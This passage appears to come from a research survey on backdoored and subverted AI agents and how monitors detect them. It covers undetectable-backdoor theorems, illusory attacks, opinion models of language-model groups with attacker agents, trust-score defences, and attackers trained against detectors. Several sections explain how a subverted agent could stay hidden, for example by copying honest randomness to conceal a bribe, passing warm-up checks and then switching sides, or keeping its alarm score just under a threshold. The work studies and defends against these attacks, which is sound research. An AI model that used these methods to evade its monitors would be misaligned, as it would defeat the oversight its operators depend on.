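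To notice this, an inspector would have to distinguish the altered vectors from ordinary normal ones without knowing k. Goldwasser and colleagues show that this is as hard as finding short vectors in *lattices*, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe this problem is hard even for quantum computers and base new encryption standards on it. However, anyone who sees an input both before and after the change can obtain the key by subtracting one from the other. Signatures don't have this weakness, since a valid signature for one message is useless for another.

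### Replies to the backdoor theorems

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the cosine network with two standard Python libraries, which suggests that the attack takes no special equipment. Their statistical tests found no difference between clean and altered networks in either the weights or the outputs. A better test might find one, so these results aren't independent evidence that detection is hard. That claim still rests on the lattice assumption.

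Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) make a more serious criticism in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. In the cosine network, someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that fool the network at least as well as those the attacker finds with the key. They construct a different backdoor for deeper networks whose first layer is random and stays fixed during training. It lets the trainer find pairs of different inputs that get almost the same output, which nobody else can do efficiently. Networks with and without this backdoor are close in total variation, so even a detector with unlimited computing power can do little better than guess.

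Neither construction covers how companies normally train language models. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) claims a formal guarantee for modern image classifiers. In one test, the backdoored model classified 93% of altered ship images as trucks, compared with 33% for a clean model. The backdoor reduced accuracy on ordinary images from 94% to 91%.

An attacker who can only mislabel some of the training data is much weaker. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that if training on labelled examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the trigger by running the same training procedure. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, a simple secret rule was easy to install and to reconstruct, while a cryptographic one could not be installed. But the defender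 needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, which an operator is unlikely to have before the first attack.

A monitor in a running team has an easier task than an inspector, because it sees each input as it arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines this task as a game. The attacker chooses a function, receives a random trigger, and alters the function so that its answer changes on the trigger but almost nowhere else. The defender receives a function and one input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger. One of the defender's strategies is to predict the function's answer on that input from its answers on a sample of other inputs, repeat this with fresh samples, and raise an alarm if most predictions disagree with the actual answer.

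With unlimited computing power, the defender almost always wins if the share of altered answers is small enough relative to the variety of functions the attacker can choose from. With limited computing power, the defender can still win if the functions are easy to learn from examples. But under strong cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works for the class of all circuits of reasonable size. Defence is also impossible if the attacker can choose the trigger freely, rather than having it drawn at random, because the defender then can't tell which of the two functions is the original.

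*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it, if the correct answers have a suitable structure. For example, a linear rule satisfies f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r). Instead of asking the model about x, the defender can pick a random r, ask about x + r and r, and subtract the second answer from the first. The chance that either question contains the trigger is extremely small. Few tasks for language models have this kind of algebraic structure, although rewording a message before passing it on might disrupt some triggers in a similar way.

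### Illusory attacks

A backdoored model behaves honestly except for rare deviations, whereas an *illusory attack* deceives its victim all the time in a way that looks normal. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) studies agents trained by reinforcement learning whose observations an attacker can replace. Let ρ be the distribution of everything the victim observes and does in an ordinary run, and ρ_ν the distribution when the attacker uses strategy ν.

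```
Perfect:   ν changes some observations, and KL(ρ ‖ ρ_ν) = 0
Relaxed:   ν minimises the victim's reward, subject to KL(ρ ‖ ρ_ν) ≤ ε
```

The divergence here averages over honest data instead of attack data, but it is zero in the same cases. Under a perfect attack, the victim can only guess whether anyone is interfering.

The paper's smallest example has one step and two possible states, with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. The victim earns an average reward of 1 if it observes the state correctly. An attacker who always reports the wrong state reduces this to 0, but the victim then observes the rarer state twice as often as it should. A perfect attacker lies every time in the rarer state and half the time in the other. Each kind of lie occurs in 1/3 of the runs, so the victim observes both states at the normal rates. Its average reward is 1/6, so staying hidden only slightly reduces the damage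 the attacker does.

For longer tasks, the perfect attack mirrors the first observation, so that a pole leaning left appears to lean right. This works because the starting states are symmetric. From then on, the attacker simulates how this imaginary system would respond to the victim's actions and shows the victim the result. Node 2 in the three-node line did the same when it simulated node 3. The attacker must know how the environment moves from one state to the next.

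Reinforcement learning produces the relaxed version. The attacker's reward is the harm to the victim minus a penalty of λ times the excess of the divergence over ε. Training alternates between improving the attack and adjusting λ, which rises when the divergence is above ε and falls when it is below. The divergence is hard to calculate for long runs, so the researchers instead used the gap between each false observation and the one that the environment's rules would predict from the previous false observation.

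They tested the attacks on four standard simulated tasks, using a detector trained on ordinary runs and set to wrongly flag about 3% of them. The table compares their attacks with SA-MDP, an earlier attack that also learns how to alter observations but does not account for the risk of detection. Each cell gives the share of episodes flagged and the victim's average reward.

| Task | No attack | SA-MDP | Relaxed illusory | Perfect illusory |
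|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3.2%, −189 | 100%, −1,387 | 3.6%, −980 | 3.0%, −1,205 |
| CartPole | 3.2%, 500 | 100%, 9 | 3.7%, 11 | 3.1%, 30 |
| HalfCheetah | 3.1%, 2,595 | 100%, −1,644 | 0%, −241 | 2.9%, 6 |
| Hopper | 2.8%, 958 | 95.6%, −762 | 1.6%, −261 | 3.1%, 679 |

The detector flagged perfect attacks about as often as honest runs, as the theory predicts. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the perfect attack reduced the victim's reward by less than a third, so hiding completely can limit the damage an attack does.

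The 0% alarm rate for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, could itself reveal the attack. With a 3.1% false-alarm rate, a system that isn't under attack would go 100 episodes without an alarm only about 4% of the time, so a monitor that counted false alarms could detect their absence. The researchers also tuned ε to this detector's sensitivity, so the relaxed attack's low rates may not hold for a different detector.

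Ten university students also watched videos of CartPole, in which a moving cart balances a pole, and of the pendulum. They judged whether each video showed the same system as an honest introductory video. They called 81% of the videos with SA-MDP, an older attack, suspicious, but only 32% of those with a relaxed illusory attack, about the same as the 34% of honest videos they called suspicious. The study was small, and observers who reject a third of honest videos are poor at detecting anything subtle.

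### When the agent itself is subverted

In these experiments, the victim is honest and is also the monitor, and the attacker controls everything it observes. A subverted team member, by contrast, can lie to its teammates about what it alone observes, but it usually can't control what they observe for themselves. One camera pointed at the pole would have exposed every attack in the table. Franzmeyer and colleagues also assume that the victim doesn't receive its true rewards during the attack, whereas a team often eventually learns whether its work succeeded.

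If the monitor sees everything the agent sees, including its instructions and memory, a subverted agent can no longer hide by acting on an invented observation. To go undetected, it must choose each action with the same probability as an honest agent would, given the real observations. It can only change how it makes its random choices. Suppose an honest purchasing agent tosses a coin to choose between two equally good suppliers. A subverted agent could instead choose supplier A exactly when A has secretly agreed to pay a bribe. If A agrees half the time, independently of everything the monitor records, the record has exactly the same distribution as an honest agent's.

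This suggests a reply to the whole argument from imitation. An agent that perfectly imitates an honest one wherever it is watched can do harm only where it is unwatched. By the earlier cap on visible harm, it does not raise the average of any loss the operator can calculate from the watched records. The bribe can hurt the company only through something the records leave out, such as a higher price the company pays later.

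The reply depends on which honest behaviour the agent imitates. If the operator tolerates reviewers that miss 12% of bugs, a subverted agent can miss 12% too and still imitate them perfectly. The average visible harm can be as high as that of the worst behaviour in the honest class. An operator can therefore reduce the harm by setting stricter standards, even if they cannot tell a subverted agent from a careless one.

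Detection also depends on when the monitoring takes place. The backdoor theorems concern a model that an inspector examines before anyone uses the secret key. When the company uses its key to get a loan approved, the bank records both the altered application and the decision. Inspecting the weights would not have helped. The bank can still notice that certain approved customers keep failing to repay, but only after it has lost the money.

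## Measurements of whether groups of language models follow linear rules

An operator with no reference model for a team of language models could try to build one from data. If the agents' opinions followed a simple linear rule, the operator could estimate the weights from past discussions, predict each agent's next opinion, and use the residuals to detect misbehavior, as in an averaging network. Four studies from 2026 test how closely groups of language models follow such rules, and their conclusions conflict.

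### Two linear models of opinion

The *DeGroot model* is the averaging network x(t+1) = Ax(t) with opinions in place of sensor values. A connected group therefore reaches consensus at a weighted average of the starting opinions.

The *Friedkin–Johnsen (FJ) model* adds a pull back toward what each agent believed at the start. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, write one agent's update as

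```
b_i(t+1) = γ_i s_i + (1 − γ_i) α_i b_i(t) + (1 − γ_i)(1 − α_i) Σ_j w_ij b_j(t)
```

Here b_i(t) is agent i's belief in round t and s_i is its initial belief. The stubbornness γ_i is the weight on the initial belief, α_i divides the remaining weight between the agent's current belief and its neighbours' beliefs, and the trust weights w_ij sum to one. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.2 and α = 0.5 was initially 90% sure of an answer and is now 70% sure, while its neighbours average 30%. Its next belief is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.58.

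The linear theory still applies to the FJ model despite the extra term. Subtracting one run from another with the same initial beliefs cancels that term and leaves a network with fixed weights. If the monitor doesn't know the initial beliefs, they become part of the unknown starting state, so a false initial belief is as undetectable as a false starting value in an averaging network.

### Ten rounds of argument over multiple-choice questions

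Abedini and colleagues tested the FJ model on six language models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and the much smaller Ministral 3 14B. Groups of four, six or eight agents discussed 100 commonsense questions and 100 questions about which software tool suits a request. One agent in each group was an attacker, told to defend a randomly chosen wrong answer as its own view. Every agent first answered alone, then read its neighbours' messages and revised its answer over ten rounds. In each round it also reported a probability for each of the five options.

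The agents were not given the equation. The researchers fitted its parameters to bring its predicted beliefs as close as possible to those the agents reported, and measured the fit with R², the share of the variation that the equation accounts for. Average R² for the six language models on the two question sets ranged from 0.851 to 0.982. When the researchers fitted the parameters only to rounds 0 to 7 and predicted rounds 8 to 10, R² was between 0.766 and 0.968. Ministral had the worst fit on every measure.

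These values are high for such a simple rule, but there are two reasons to discount them. The discussions usually settled in fewer than ten rounds, so a forecast that nothing changes after round 7 might also have done well, and the published fit statistics don't include that comparison. The prompts may also have made the agents more linear, because moving a fixed percentage of the way toward a peer is a linear rule. Highly agreeable agents had instructions to shift 70–80% of their belief toward a peer who gave any reasons, and the least agreeable agents had instructions to shift by 2–5% at most.

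The FJ model also predicts how far one attacker can move a group. A single agent that never changes its mind eventually converts everyone connected to it if nobody has any pull toward their initial belief (γ = 0). When honest agents do have that pull, the attacker's opinion makes up only part of the final average opinion, in a proportion that depends on the layout. The middle column below is a new calculation from the paper's formulas for six agents, using γ = 0.2, α = 0.5 and equal trust in all neighbours. The last column shows how often the attack worked in the six-agent experiments, measured as the share of honest agents that switched from a right answer to a wrong one on questions the group got right without an attacker.

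| Position of the attacker | Calculated share of the final average | Measured attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Complete graph | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Outer agent of a star | 0.29 | 0.24 |

The two columns measure different things, so only their rankings can be compared, and these agree. An attacker persuades best from the hub of a star, where it can also hide according to the connectivity limit. Adding honest agents generally lowered the attacker's success, but less so when the attacker was the hub. In the formulas with these parameters, the hub's share never falls below 0.67, however many agents join, while the other two shares shrink toward zero.

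### Long discussions drift toward the model's own opinion

The FJ model did well in short discussions of questions with right answers, but longer discussions of contested topics gave a different result. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, 2026), 20 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash discussed subjects such as Bitcoin, veganism and remote work for 80 rounds. Each agent started with an assigned stance (for, neutral or against), and its prompt stated how much weight to give its own previous opinion. A separate language model then scored every message from −3 to 3, and the researchers rescaled the scores to between 0 and 1.

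The DeGroot model predicts that disagreement shrinks each round by a roughly constant factor, equal to the second-largest eigenvalue, in absolute value, of the weight table A. In the three-node line this factor is 1/2, so disagreement halves every round. In a network where it is 0.8, halving takes about three rounds. Across 110 experiments with language models, disagreement decayed exponentially, and the time it took to halve closely matched the time predicted from the eigenvalue.

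The model failed to predict the group's final opinion. Its forecasts had a typical error of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they picked the right category (for, neutral or against) 32% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Groups that started strongly in favour of Bitcoin often turned against it, and groups discussing veganism drifted in favour of it.

These two findings are compatible if each update also contains a small constant pull toward the model's own opinion. The following calculation is new. Let b be that opinion and β the strength of the pull:

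```
x(t+1) = (1 − β) A x(t) + β b
```

Disagreement still shrinks exponentially. With β = 0.05 and an eigenvalue of 0.8, it halves every 2.5 rounds instead of every 3.1. But the weight of the starting opinions in the group's average also falls by 5% each round, so after 80 rounds it is less than 2%.

*Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (Probine, Bayiz and colleagues, 2026) measured such a pull. The researchers simulated 30 social-media users, using small versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 or Gemma 3, who posted about climate change, vaccines or gun control. For each language model and topic, they fitted eight linear and nearly linear models to 24 discussions and tested them on eight others. This is harder than predicting the last rounds of a discussion from its earlier ones, because the parameters have to work for new groups.

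The FJ model did no better than DeGroot averaging. Adding a constant pull toward one opinion shared by all the agents reduced the accumulated error in the group's average opinion by up to 88%. The fitted weight on this shared opinion was between 0.17 and 0.37, and the weight on the agents' own starting opinions never exceeded 0.04. Several times, the model that best predicted the new discussions was one in which the agents ignored each other.

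Probine and colleagues warn that the pull may partly come from the prompts or from the way they measured opinions. They also estimated a separate weight for every link in the network, which improved the fit to the discussions used for estimation but gave little or no improvement on new ones. The filters of Pasqualetti and colleagues need those individual weights.

### The same number has different effects in different words

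In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) measured single updates directly instead of fitting whole discussions. The experiment used 45 claims, some true, some false and some unsettled, and eight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each model received a chat history in which it appeared to have already given a probability that a claim was true, followed by a message with a peer's estimate. Dhayalkar then calculated the model's new estimate from the probabilities it assigned to possible numerical answers, which avoids the noise of sampling one answer.

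If an agent averages its estimate with a peer's, its new estimate must lie between the two. Depending on the model, between 22% and 68% of updates fell outside that range. Many of these may reflect the model's own opinion, because a model's estimate also drifts when it receives no messages. Updates that fell outside the range and moved against that drift made up 4% to 38% of the total, and less than 13% for seven of the eight models.

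Some agents moved away from their peer's figure. An agent that goes from 35% to 29% after hearing 65% has given its peer a weight of −0.2. The weight was negative in 5% to 24% of exchanges with a clear disagreement. Dhayalkar concludes that the classical model has the wrong mathematical form. Negative weights rule out averaging, but a linear network can have them, and the general theorems of Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo allow for them.

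The effect of wording is a bigger problem for the linear theory. The size of an agent's update depended on whether a peer stated the same number plainly, confidently, hesitantly or at greater length. Dhayalkar used the measured updates to simulate 10,000 agents. With identical networks and starting opinions, a population based on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 ended at an average opinion of 0.30 when messages were confident and 0.61 when they were hesitant. No fixed table of weights can describe both outcomes. Because an attacker can choose its words, a monitor that records only the numbers has to allow for a range of honest responses to each one.

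### Why the studies disagree

The four studies don't measure the same thing when they refer to an opinion.

| Study | Setting | Where the opinion comes from | Result for linear averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abedini and colleagues | 4–8 agents, 10 rounds, an attacker in each group | The agent reports a probability for each option | The FJ model fits well |
| Yazici and colleagues | 20 agents, 80 rounds | Another language model scores each message | Right speed, wrong destination |
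| Probine and colleagues | 30 agents, about 10 time steps | Software compares each post with a text for and a text against | Needs a shared pull |
| Dhayalkar | Single exchanges, and groups of 12 over 8 rounds | The model's probabilities for numerical answers | Tolerable for one step, wrong destination |

Each method has its own errors. Yazici and colleagues' experiments use a seven-point score whose points are 0.17 apart after rescaling, so small changes are lost. Probine and colleagues compared their software's scores with human ratings of 100 posts about climate change and found only a moderate correlation. The scores were noisier for posts sceptical about human causes. This kind of noise can make neighbours look less influential than they are.

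The choice of starting opinion probably explains more of the disagreement, though none of the studies tests this. Abedini and colleagues let each honest agent answer alone first, so its initial belief was already the language model's own opinion, and a pull toward one is almost the same as a pull toward the other. Probine and colleagues separated the two by assigning agents stances that the language model might not hold, and found a much stronger pull toward the model's own opinion than toward the assigned stance. If this explanation is right, agents in all four studies tend to return to the language model's own opinion, and the FJ model fits when the experiment starts them there.

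A constant pull would leave much of the linear theory usable. Subtracting one run from another cancels the pull, just as it cancels the initial beliefs in the FJ model, but it doesn't cancel the dependence on wording.

The studies also seem to disagree about whether the layout matters. In Dhayalkar's groups of 12 real agents, changing the layout shifted the final belief in false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the language model shifted it by up to 0.82. But these groups had no attacker, and a layout that has little effect on honest agents' final beliefs can still determine how many of them an attacker can reach.

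Dhayalkar added stubborn agents to the large simulations. They made up to 10% of the population and held firmly to a belief of 0.95 in the claim. They moved the final average by at most 0.15, but often prevented agreement. With Llama 3.1, the share of simulations that reached consensus fell from 100% to zero. These stubborn agents only stated a number, and each honest agent heard from one random neighbour per round, so it met a stubborn one about three times in 30 rounds. Abedini and colleagues' attackers argued their case, and their prompts could tell them to push harder when others disagreed. An attacker at the hub also wrote every message that the outer agents received. These differences make the two results less contradictory than they look.

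### How large a deviation the fitting error can hide

If an operator accepts the FJ model anyway and uses it to predict each agent's report, the typical prediction error determines how small a deviation the operator can notice. In Abedini and colleagues' fits, the mean squared error was about 0.002 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.02 for Ministral. Taking square roots gives typical errors of about 0.045 and 0.14 in a single reported probability. If the alarm threshold is three times the typical error, an agent running on Gemini can misreport a probability by 0.13 without triggering the alarm, and one running on Ministral by 0.42.

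The real limits are probably worse. With five options, some are usually so implausible that their probabilities stay near zero, which almost any model can predict well. If all the error came from two contested options, the typical error for those two would be about 0.07 and 0.22. These errors also come from parameters fitted to the same discussions, including the attacker. An operator needs parameters from earlier, honest discussions, which would presumably fit a new discussion less well.

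Averaging over many reports can reveal a smaller deviation if it always goes in the same direction. To detect a steady deviation of 0.02 at three standard errors, the operator needs about 46 reports if the typical error is 0.045 and about 440 if it is 0.14, assuming independent errors. An attacker that favours option A in one discussion and option C in the next doesn't produce a steady deviation, so the operator would have to guess which direction to look in.

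The FJ model limits the damage from deviations this small. This argument is new, but it follows from the model's equation alone. Suppose a subverted agent adds at most d to its update in each round. Each round also multiplies the accumulated disturbance by at most 1 − γ, so no belief can move by more than d/γ. With γ = 0.2, α = 0.5 and six agents, the honest agents' beliefs move by at most about 0.6d in a complete graph and 2d when the attacker is the hub. For d = 0.045, these limits are 0.03 and 0.09, which matter only when two answers are nearly tied. The shared pull that Probine and colleagues measured also limits the disturbance. In a pure DeGroot network, γ is zero and small pushes can add up without limit.

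A linear model is less useful for inferring what happened elsewhere in the network, which is what the classical filters do. For Llama 3.1 agents discussing gun control, Probine and colleagues fitted a weight of 0.004 on neighbours' opinions. If all of an agent's neighbours switched from one extreme to the other, its next opinion would change by only about 0.008 on a scale from −1 to 1. The fit's typical error was 0.24, so a monitor reading an agent's posts would learn practically nothing about what its neighbours had written.

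### Stubborn agents and subverted agents

Even a perfect fit to the FJ model would not let an operator distinguish an attacker from an honest agent that refuses to change its belief. Abedini and colleagues model an attacker as an agent with γ = 1, which never moves from its initial belief. An honest agent that has looked up the answer and refuses to give in to five mistaken colleagues also has γ = 1. Both follow the equation exactly, so neither leaves a residual. They differ only in whether their belief is true, which the model does not represent.

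An operator who treated extreme stubbornness as suspicious in itself would penalize the agents that resist an attack. Abedini and colleagues recommend making honest agents more stubborn, for example with strict instructions or by tying their answers to a verified database. In their experiments this generally made attacks less successful, but it also makes honest agents look more like attackers. Abedini and colleagues also point out that stubborn agents are worse at reaching agreement when the right answer is unclear.

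Checking for stubbornness would at least force an attacker to give up some influence. To avoid standing out, the attacker could imitate the others' parameters (γ = 0.2 and α = 0.5) and lie only about its initial belief. By the same kind of calculation as before, its share of the final average would then fall from 0.72 to 0.43 at the hub of a star, from 0.29 to 0.11 on the outside of a star, and from 0.40 to 0.17 in a complete graph. The operator can't detect this attacker from its beliefs, but the attacker has no more influence than an honest agent in the same position whose initial belief is wrong. As with any honest class, the benefit depends on how much honest agents vary.

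### Trust based on known answers

An operator needs some answers from another source to tell whether a stubborn agent is right or wrong. Abedini and colleagues built a defence in which the operator mixes in questions with known answers and gives each agent a trust score based on the accuracy of its answers before it hears from the others. Every message then carries its sender's score, and the operator prompts agents to follow the most trusted answer instead of the majority.

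In the *warm-up* version, ten questions at the beginning permanently set the agents' scores. An agent that gets eight of them right receives a score of 0.8² = 0.64. In the *random checks* version, every agent starts at 0.5 and the operator updates the scores on a randomly chosen 20% of the real questions. A third version combines the two. The tests also included an adaptive attacker that knows which questions belong to the warm-up and answers them correctly. The table gives the share of successful attacks, and the last column is a new average over the five models.

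| Attacker and defence | Ministral 3 14B | Qwen3 235B | GPT-5 mini | GPT-OSS 120B | MiniMax M2.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no defence | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Ordinary, random checks | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Ordinary, warm-up | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Adaptive, warm-up | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
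| Adaptive, both | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.22 |

Against an ordinary attacker, the warm-up cut the average attack success rate by more than two thirds. Against the adaptive attacker, it was much worse than no defence, because the operator was telling the honest agents to trust the attacker. The combined version brings the average success rate back only to its level without any defence, and for three of the five models the rate is still higher. Abedini and colleagues nevertheless present it as an effective countermeasure.

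The checks also look only at an agent's first answer, before the discussion starts. An attacker could answer correctly at first, then pretend to change its mind in the next round and argue for the wrong option without lowering its trust score. Neither of these attackers does this. Scoring later answers as well would close this gap, but would also penalise honest agents that the attacker has misled.

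The trust scores come from comparing the agents' answers with known correct ones, so they would work the same way even if the agents' beliefs followed no linear or other simple rule. The FJ model explains why reducing an attacker's weight should help, but it isn't needed to identify whose weight to reduce.

### What a reported belief leaves out

A belief over five options is five numbers that add up to one, while the message that goes with it may run to several paragraphs. A subverted agent could report normal numbers and put a harmful instruction, a false citation or faulty code in the text. The FJ residual would be zero, so we can't tell from a good fit to the numbers how well a deviation in the text is hidden.

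The numbers are also the agent's own report of its beliefs. In Abedini and colleagues' experiments, the attacker was told to argue openly for one option, so its report matched its argument. An attacker that wanted to avoid detection could report growing doubts while arguing as forcefully as before. Dhayalkar's method of reading beliefs from the model's probabilities would make this harder for an attacker that controls only the prompt, but it requires access to those probabilities and covers only the question the operator asks.

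Multiple-choice discussions also leave out private information. All the honest agents read the same question, and any of them could work out the answer alone. In a working team, agents often have to rely on what only one of them has seen. The agents in the tool questions chose a tool by name but never used it, so no agent had a result to misreport. The experiments therefore measure how easily one agent can talk others out of a correct answer, and they don't cover cases where the others have no answer of their own.

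## Experiments with reinforcement-learning teams and attackers that know the detector

Experiments with teams trained by reinforcement learning have three features that the multiple-choice discussions lacked: team members act on private observations, researchers can measure an attack's harm by the team's reward, and they can train an attacker against a particular detector. The strength of the evidence depends on which attacks researchers have tried.

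### Predicting a teammate's next action

In the detector that Kazari and colleagues built in 2023, each agent has a predictor for each of its teammates. The predictor is a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. It uses everything agent i has observed so far to estimate the probability of each action that agent j might take next. It learns from 20,000 episodes (complete runs of the task) of honest play, after the team itself has finished training. The predictor serves the same purpose as the table A in the linear theory, but it gives probabilities instead of an exact value, because even a teammate that never acts at random looks random to an observer that can't see what the teammate sees.

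The detector turns a series of actions into a single score. Let p_l(a) be the predicted probability of action a at step l, and a_l the action that the teammate took. The score is an average over the last w steps:

```
c(t) = (1/w) Σ log( p_l(a_l) / max_a p_l(a) ),   l = t−w+1, …, t
```

Agent i raises an alarm if the score falls below a threshold β. Because the formula divides by the highest predicted probability, an unlikely action lowers the score a lot only if the predictor was confident about some other action. Here is a made-up example with three steps:

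| Step | Highest predicted probability | Probability of the action taken | Log ratio | Average so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.22 | −0.11 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.02 | −3.81 | −1.34 |

With a threshold of −1, the alarm goes off at step 3. If the same strange action had followed 99 ordinary steps averaging −0.1, and the window covered the whole episode, the score would have been only −0.14. A shorter window dilutes the action less, but the score fluctuates more, so the operator has to lower the threshold to avoid false alarms. In the experiments, short windows made detection slower overall.

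An agent gets the highest possible score, zero, by always taking the action its teammates most expect. A subverted agent that does this never triggers the alarm, even if an honest agent would sometimes have surprised its teammates for a good reason.

Kazari and colleagues tested the detector on two battles in the video game StarCraft II, a chase in which three agents hunt a prey, and a game in which five agents collect food. An adversary subverted one agent, and an alarm from any teammate counted as detection. In the action attack, an adversary trained to minimise the team's reward chose the agent's actions. In the observation attack, the adversary altered what the agent observed to make the agent act badly. The table gives the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the probability that the detector rates a random attacked episode as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing gives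 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

| Task | Action attack | Observation attack |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 5 units | 1 | 0.999 |
| StarCraft, 10 units | 1 | 0.999 |
| Chase | 0.980 | 0.960 |
| Food collection | 0.979 | 0.873 |

In the larger battle, the detector needed fewer than ten steps on average, in episodes of up to 150 steps, with almost no false alarms. It was slower in the chase, where the agents have only five possible actions. These look about equally likely at the start, so no action is surprising.

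### An attacker trained against the detector

Neither of those attacks is designed to avoid detection, so Kazari and colleagues also trained an attacker with access to every teammate's predictions and thresholds. They call an attack *expectedly undetectable* if its expected score never falls below the threshold, at any step or for any teammate. The attacker is trained to minimize the team's reward while remaining expectedly undetectable.

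This problem is intractable because each constraint depends on a whole window of past actions. Kazari and colleagues replace the constraints with a single one for each teammate, on the discounted sum of the log ratios z(t):

```
E[ Σ γ^(t−1) z(t) ] ≥ β / (1 − γ)
```

The discount factor γ is below one, so later steps count for less. The new constraint is looser than expected undetectability. If the expected score never falls below β, neither does the expected average from the first step to any later one, and (1 − γ) times the discounted sum is a weighted average of those averages. Every expectedly undetectable policy therefore meets the new constraint, as do some other policies. So the most harm possible under the new constraint is an upper bound on the harm from any expectedly undetectable attack.

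To look for this maximum, the attacker learns from a reward that, at each step, equals the harm plus λ times the log ratio. A larger λ makes the attacker more cautious. The full procedure alternates between training the attacker and adjusting λ until the attacker just meets the constraint.

The upper bound applies to the best possible attack, though, which training may not find. A trained attack shows that at least this much harm is possible, but another attack might do more. The procedure converges only if every round of training finds a nearly optimal policy, which neural network training doesn't guarantee. The attacker also learned by a form of deep Q-learning, which picks the action with the highest estimated value rather than randomising. *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel* (2021) shows, for a single agent and a different measure of stealth, that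 the best attack generally has to randomise.

The definition also excludes some attacks that raise no alarm in most episodes. Suppose the threshold is −1.5 and a subverted agent behaves honestly in nine episodes out of ten, scoring −0.5 each time. In the tenth it commits blatant sabotage and scores −12. Its expected score is −1.65, so it isn't expectedly undetectable and the bound doesn't cover it, even though it raises no alarm in 90% of episodes. Conversely, an attack whose expected score is exactly at the threshold will often score below it by chance and raise an alarm.

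To measure how much harm the trained attacker still did, Kazari and colleagues fixed the false-alarm rate and varied the attacker's caution. In the StarCraft battles and the chase, the attackers that were harder to detect also did less harm. In the food game, one attacker did as much harm as the ordinary action attack, but the detector caught it in only about 20% of episodes. The detector had an AUC of 0.979 against the ordinary attack in the same game, so a high AUC against an attacker that isn't hiding is weak evidence that the detector will catch one that is.

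Kazari and colleagues suggest two reasons. Teammates can't judge each other's actions if their observations have little in common, and a small change in one agent's behaviour can ruin a task that needs very precise cooperation. The earlier cap on visible harm doesn't apply, because this detector scores actions, not rewards.

A 20% detection rate can be useful if the same agent stays subverted for many episodes. A new calculation, which assumes independent episodes and a 1% false-alarm rate, shows that an operator who investigates any agent after two alarms in 20 episodes will investigate a subverted agent 93% of the time and an honest one less than 2% of the time. This rule doesn't help if the first failure is a disaster.

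How long each side trains may also matter. In these experiments, the predictors and the attackers each trained for 20,000 episodes. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a single agent that has no model of its environment and faces an attacker who has intercepted its channel. Its detection guarantees depend on the agent having learned more accurately than the attacker, and the agent needs training in proportion to the attacker's. Proven limits on harm are rarer for teams, but *Lie Rarely, Lie Big* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) proves a limit on the harm a subverted robot can do in a team run by language models, and reports that the limit held in experiments.

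### Continuous actions and a surprisingly good random attacker

The 2023 detector needs a list of possible actions, which doesn't suit robots that set the force on each joint. Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2025), in *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, replace the list with a normal distribution. The network now predicts the mean μ of a teammate's action and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the action's components vary together. The log ratio becomes

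```
z = −½ (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)
```

If the prediction is right and an action consists of d numbers, z has mean m = −d/2 and variance s² = d/2 in every situation. The detector can therefore use the same baseline throughout. It keeps two running totals, a standard method called CUSUM:

```
low  ← max{0, low  + (m − z)/s − k}
high ← max{0, high + (z − m)/s − k}
```

The allowance k keeps ordinary fluctuations from building up. Suppose d = 4, k = 0.5 and the alarm threshold is 5. Then m = −2 and s ≈ 1.41. An agent whose z is −4 at every step adds 0.91 to the low total each time and triggers the alarm at step 6. An agent that always takes exactly the expected action has z = 0, and the high total rises just as fast. So unlike the 2023 detector, this one can also catch an agent that is too predictable.

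In honest runs, the average of z was within 2% of the theoretical value in all four test tasks. This supports the method, but a matching average doesn't prove that the distribution is normal. Suppose a robot will go left or right around an obstacle that its teammate can't see. A single normal distribution would be centred on the middle, where no honest robot would go. Kazari and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation can fail in cases like this, and suggest a central monitor may be necessary when it does.

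They tested four attacks besides the ordinary action attack. One takes random actions, one slightly alters each honest action in a harmful direction, and two are trained attackers with access to the detector's scores, one more cautious than the other. The table combines two sets of published results. The first figure in each cell is the harm, newly calculated as a percentage of the reward lost under the ordinary action attack, and the second is the detector's AUC. The AUC against the ordinary action attack was at least 0.993 in every task.

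| Task | Random actions | Small alterations | Trained, less cautious | Trained, more cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five robots carrying a package | 66%, 0.995 | 32%, 0.674 | 89%, 0.929 | 81%, 0.954 |
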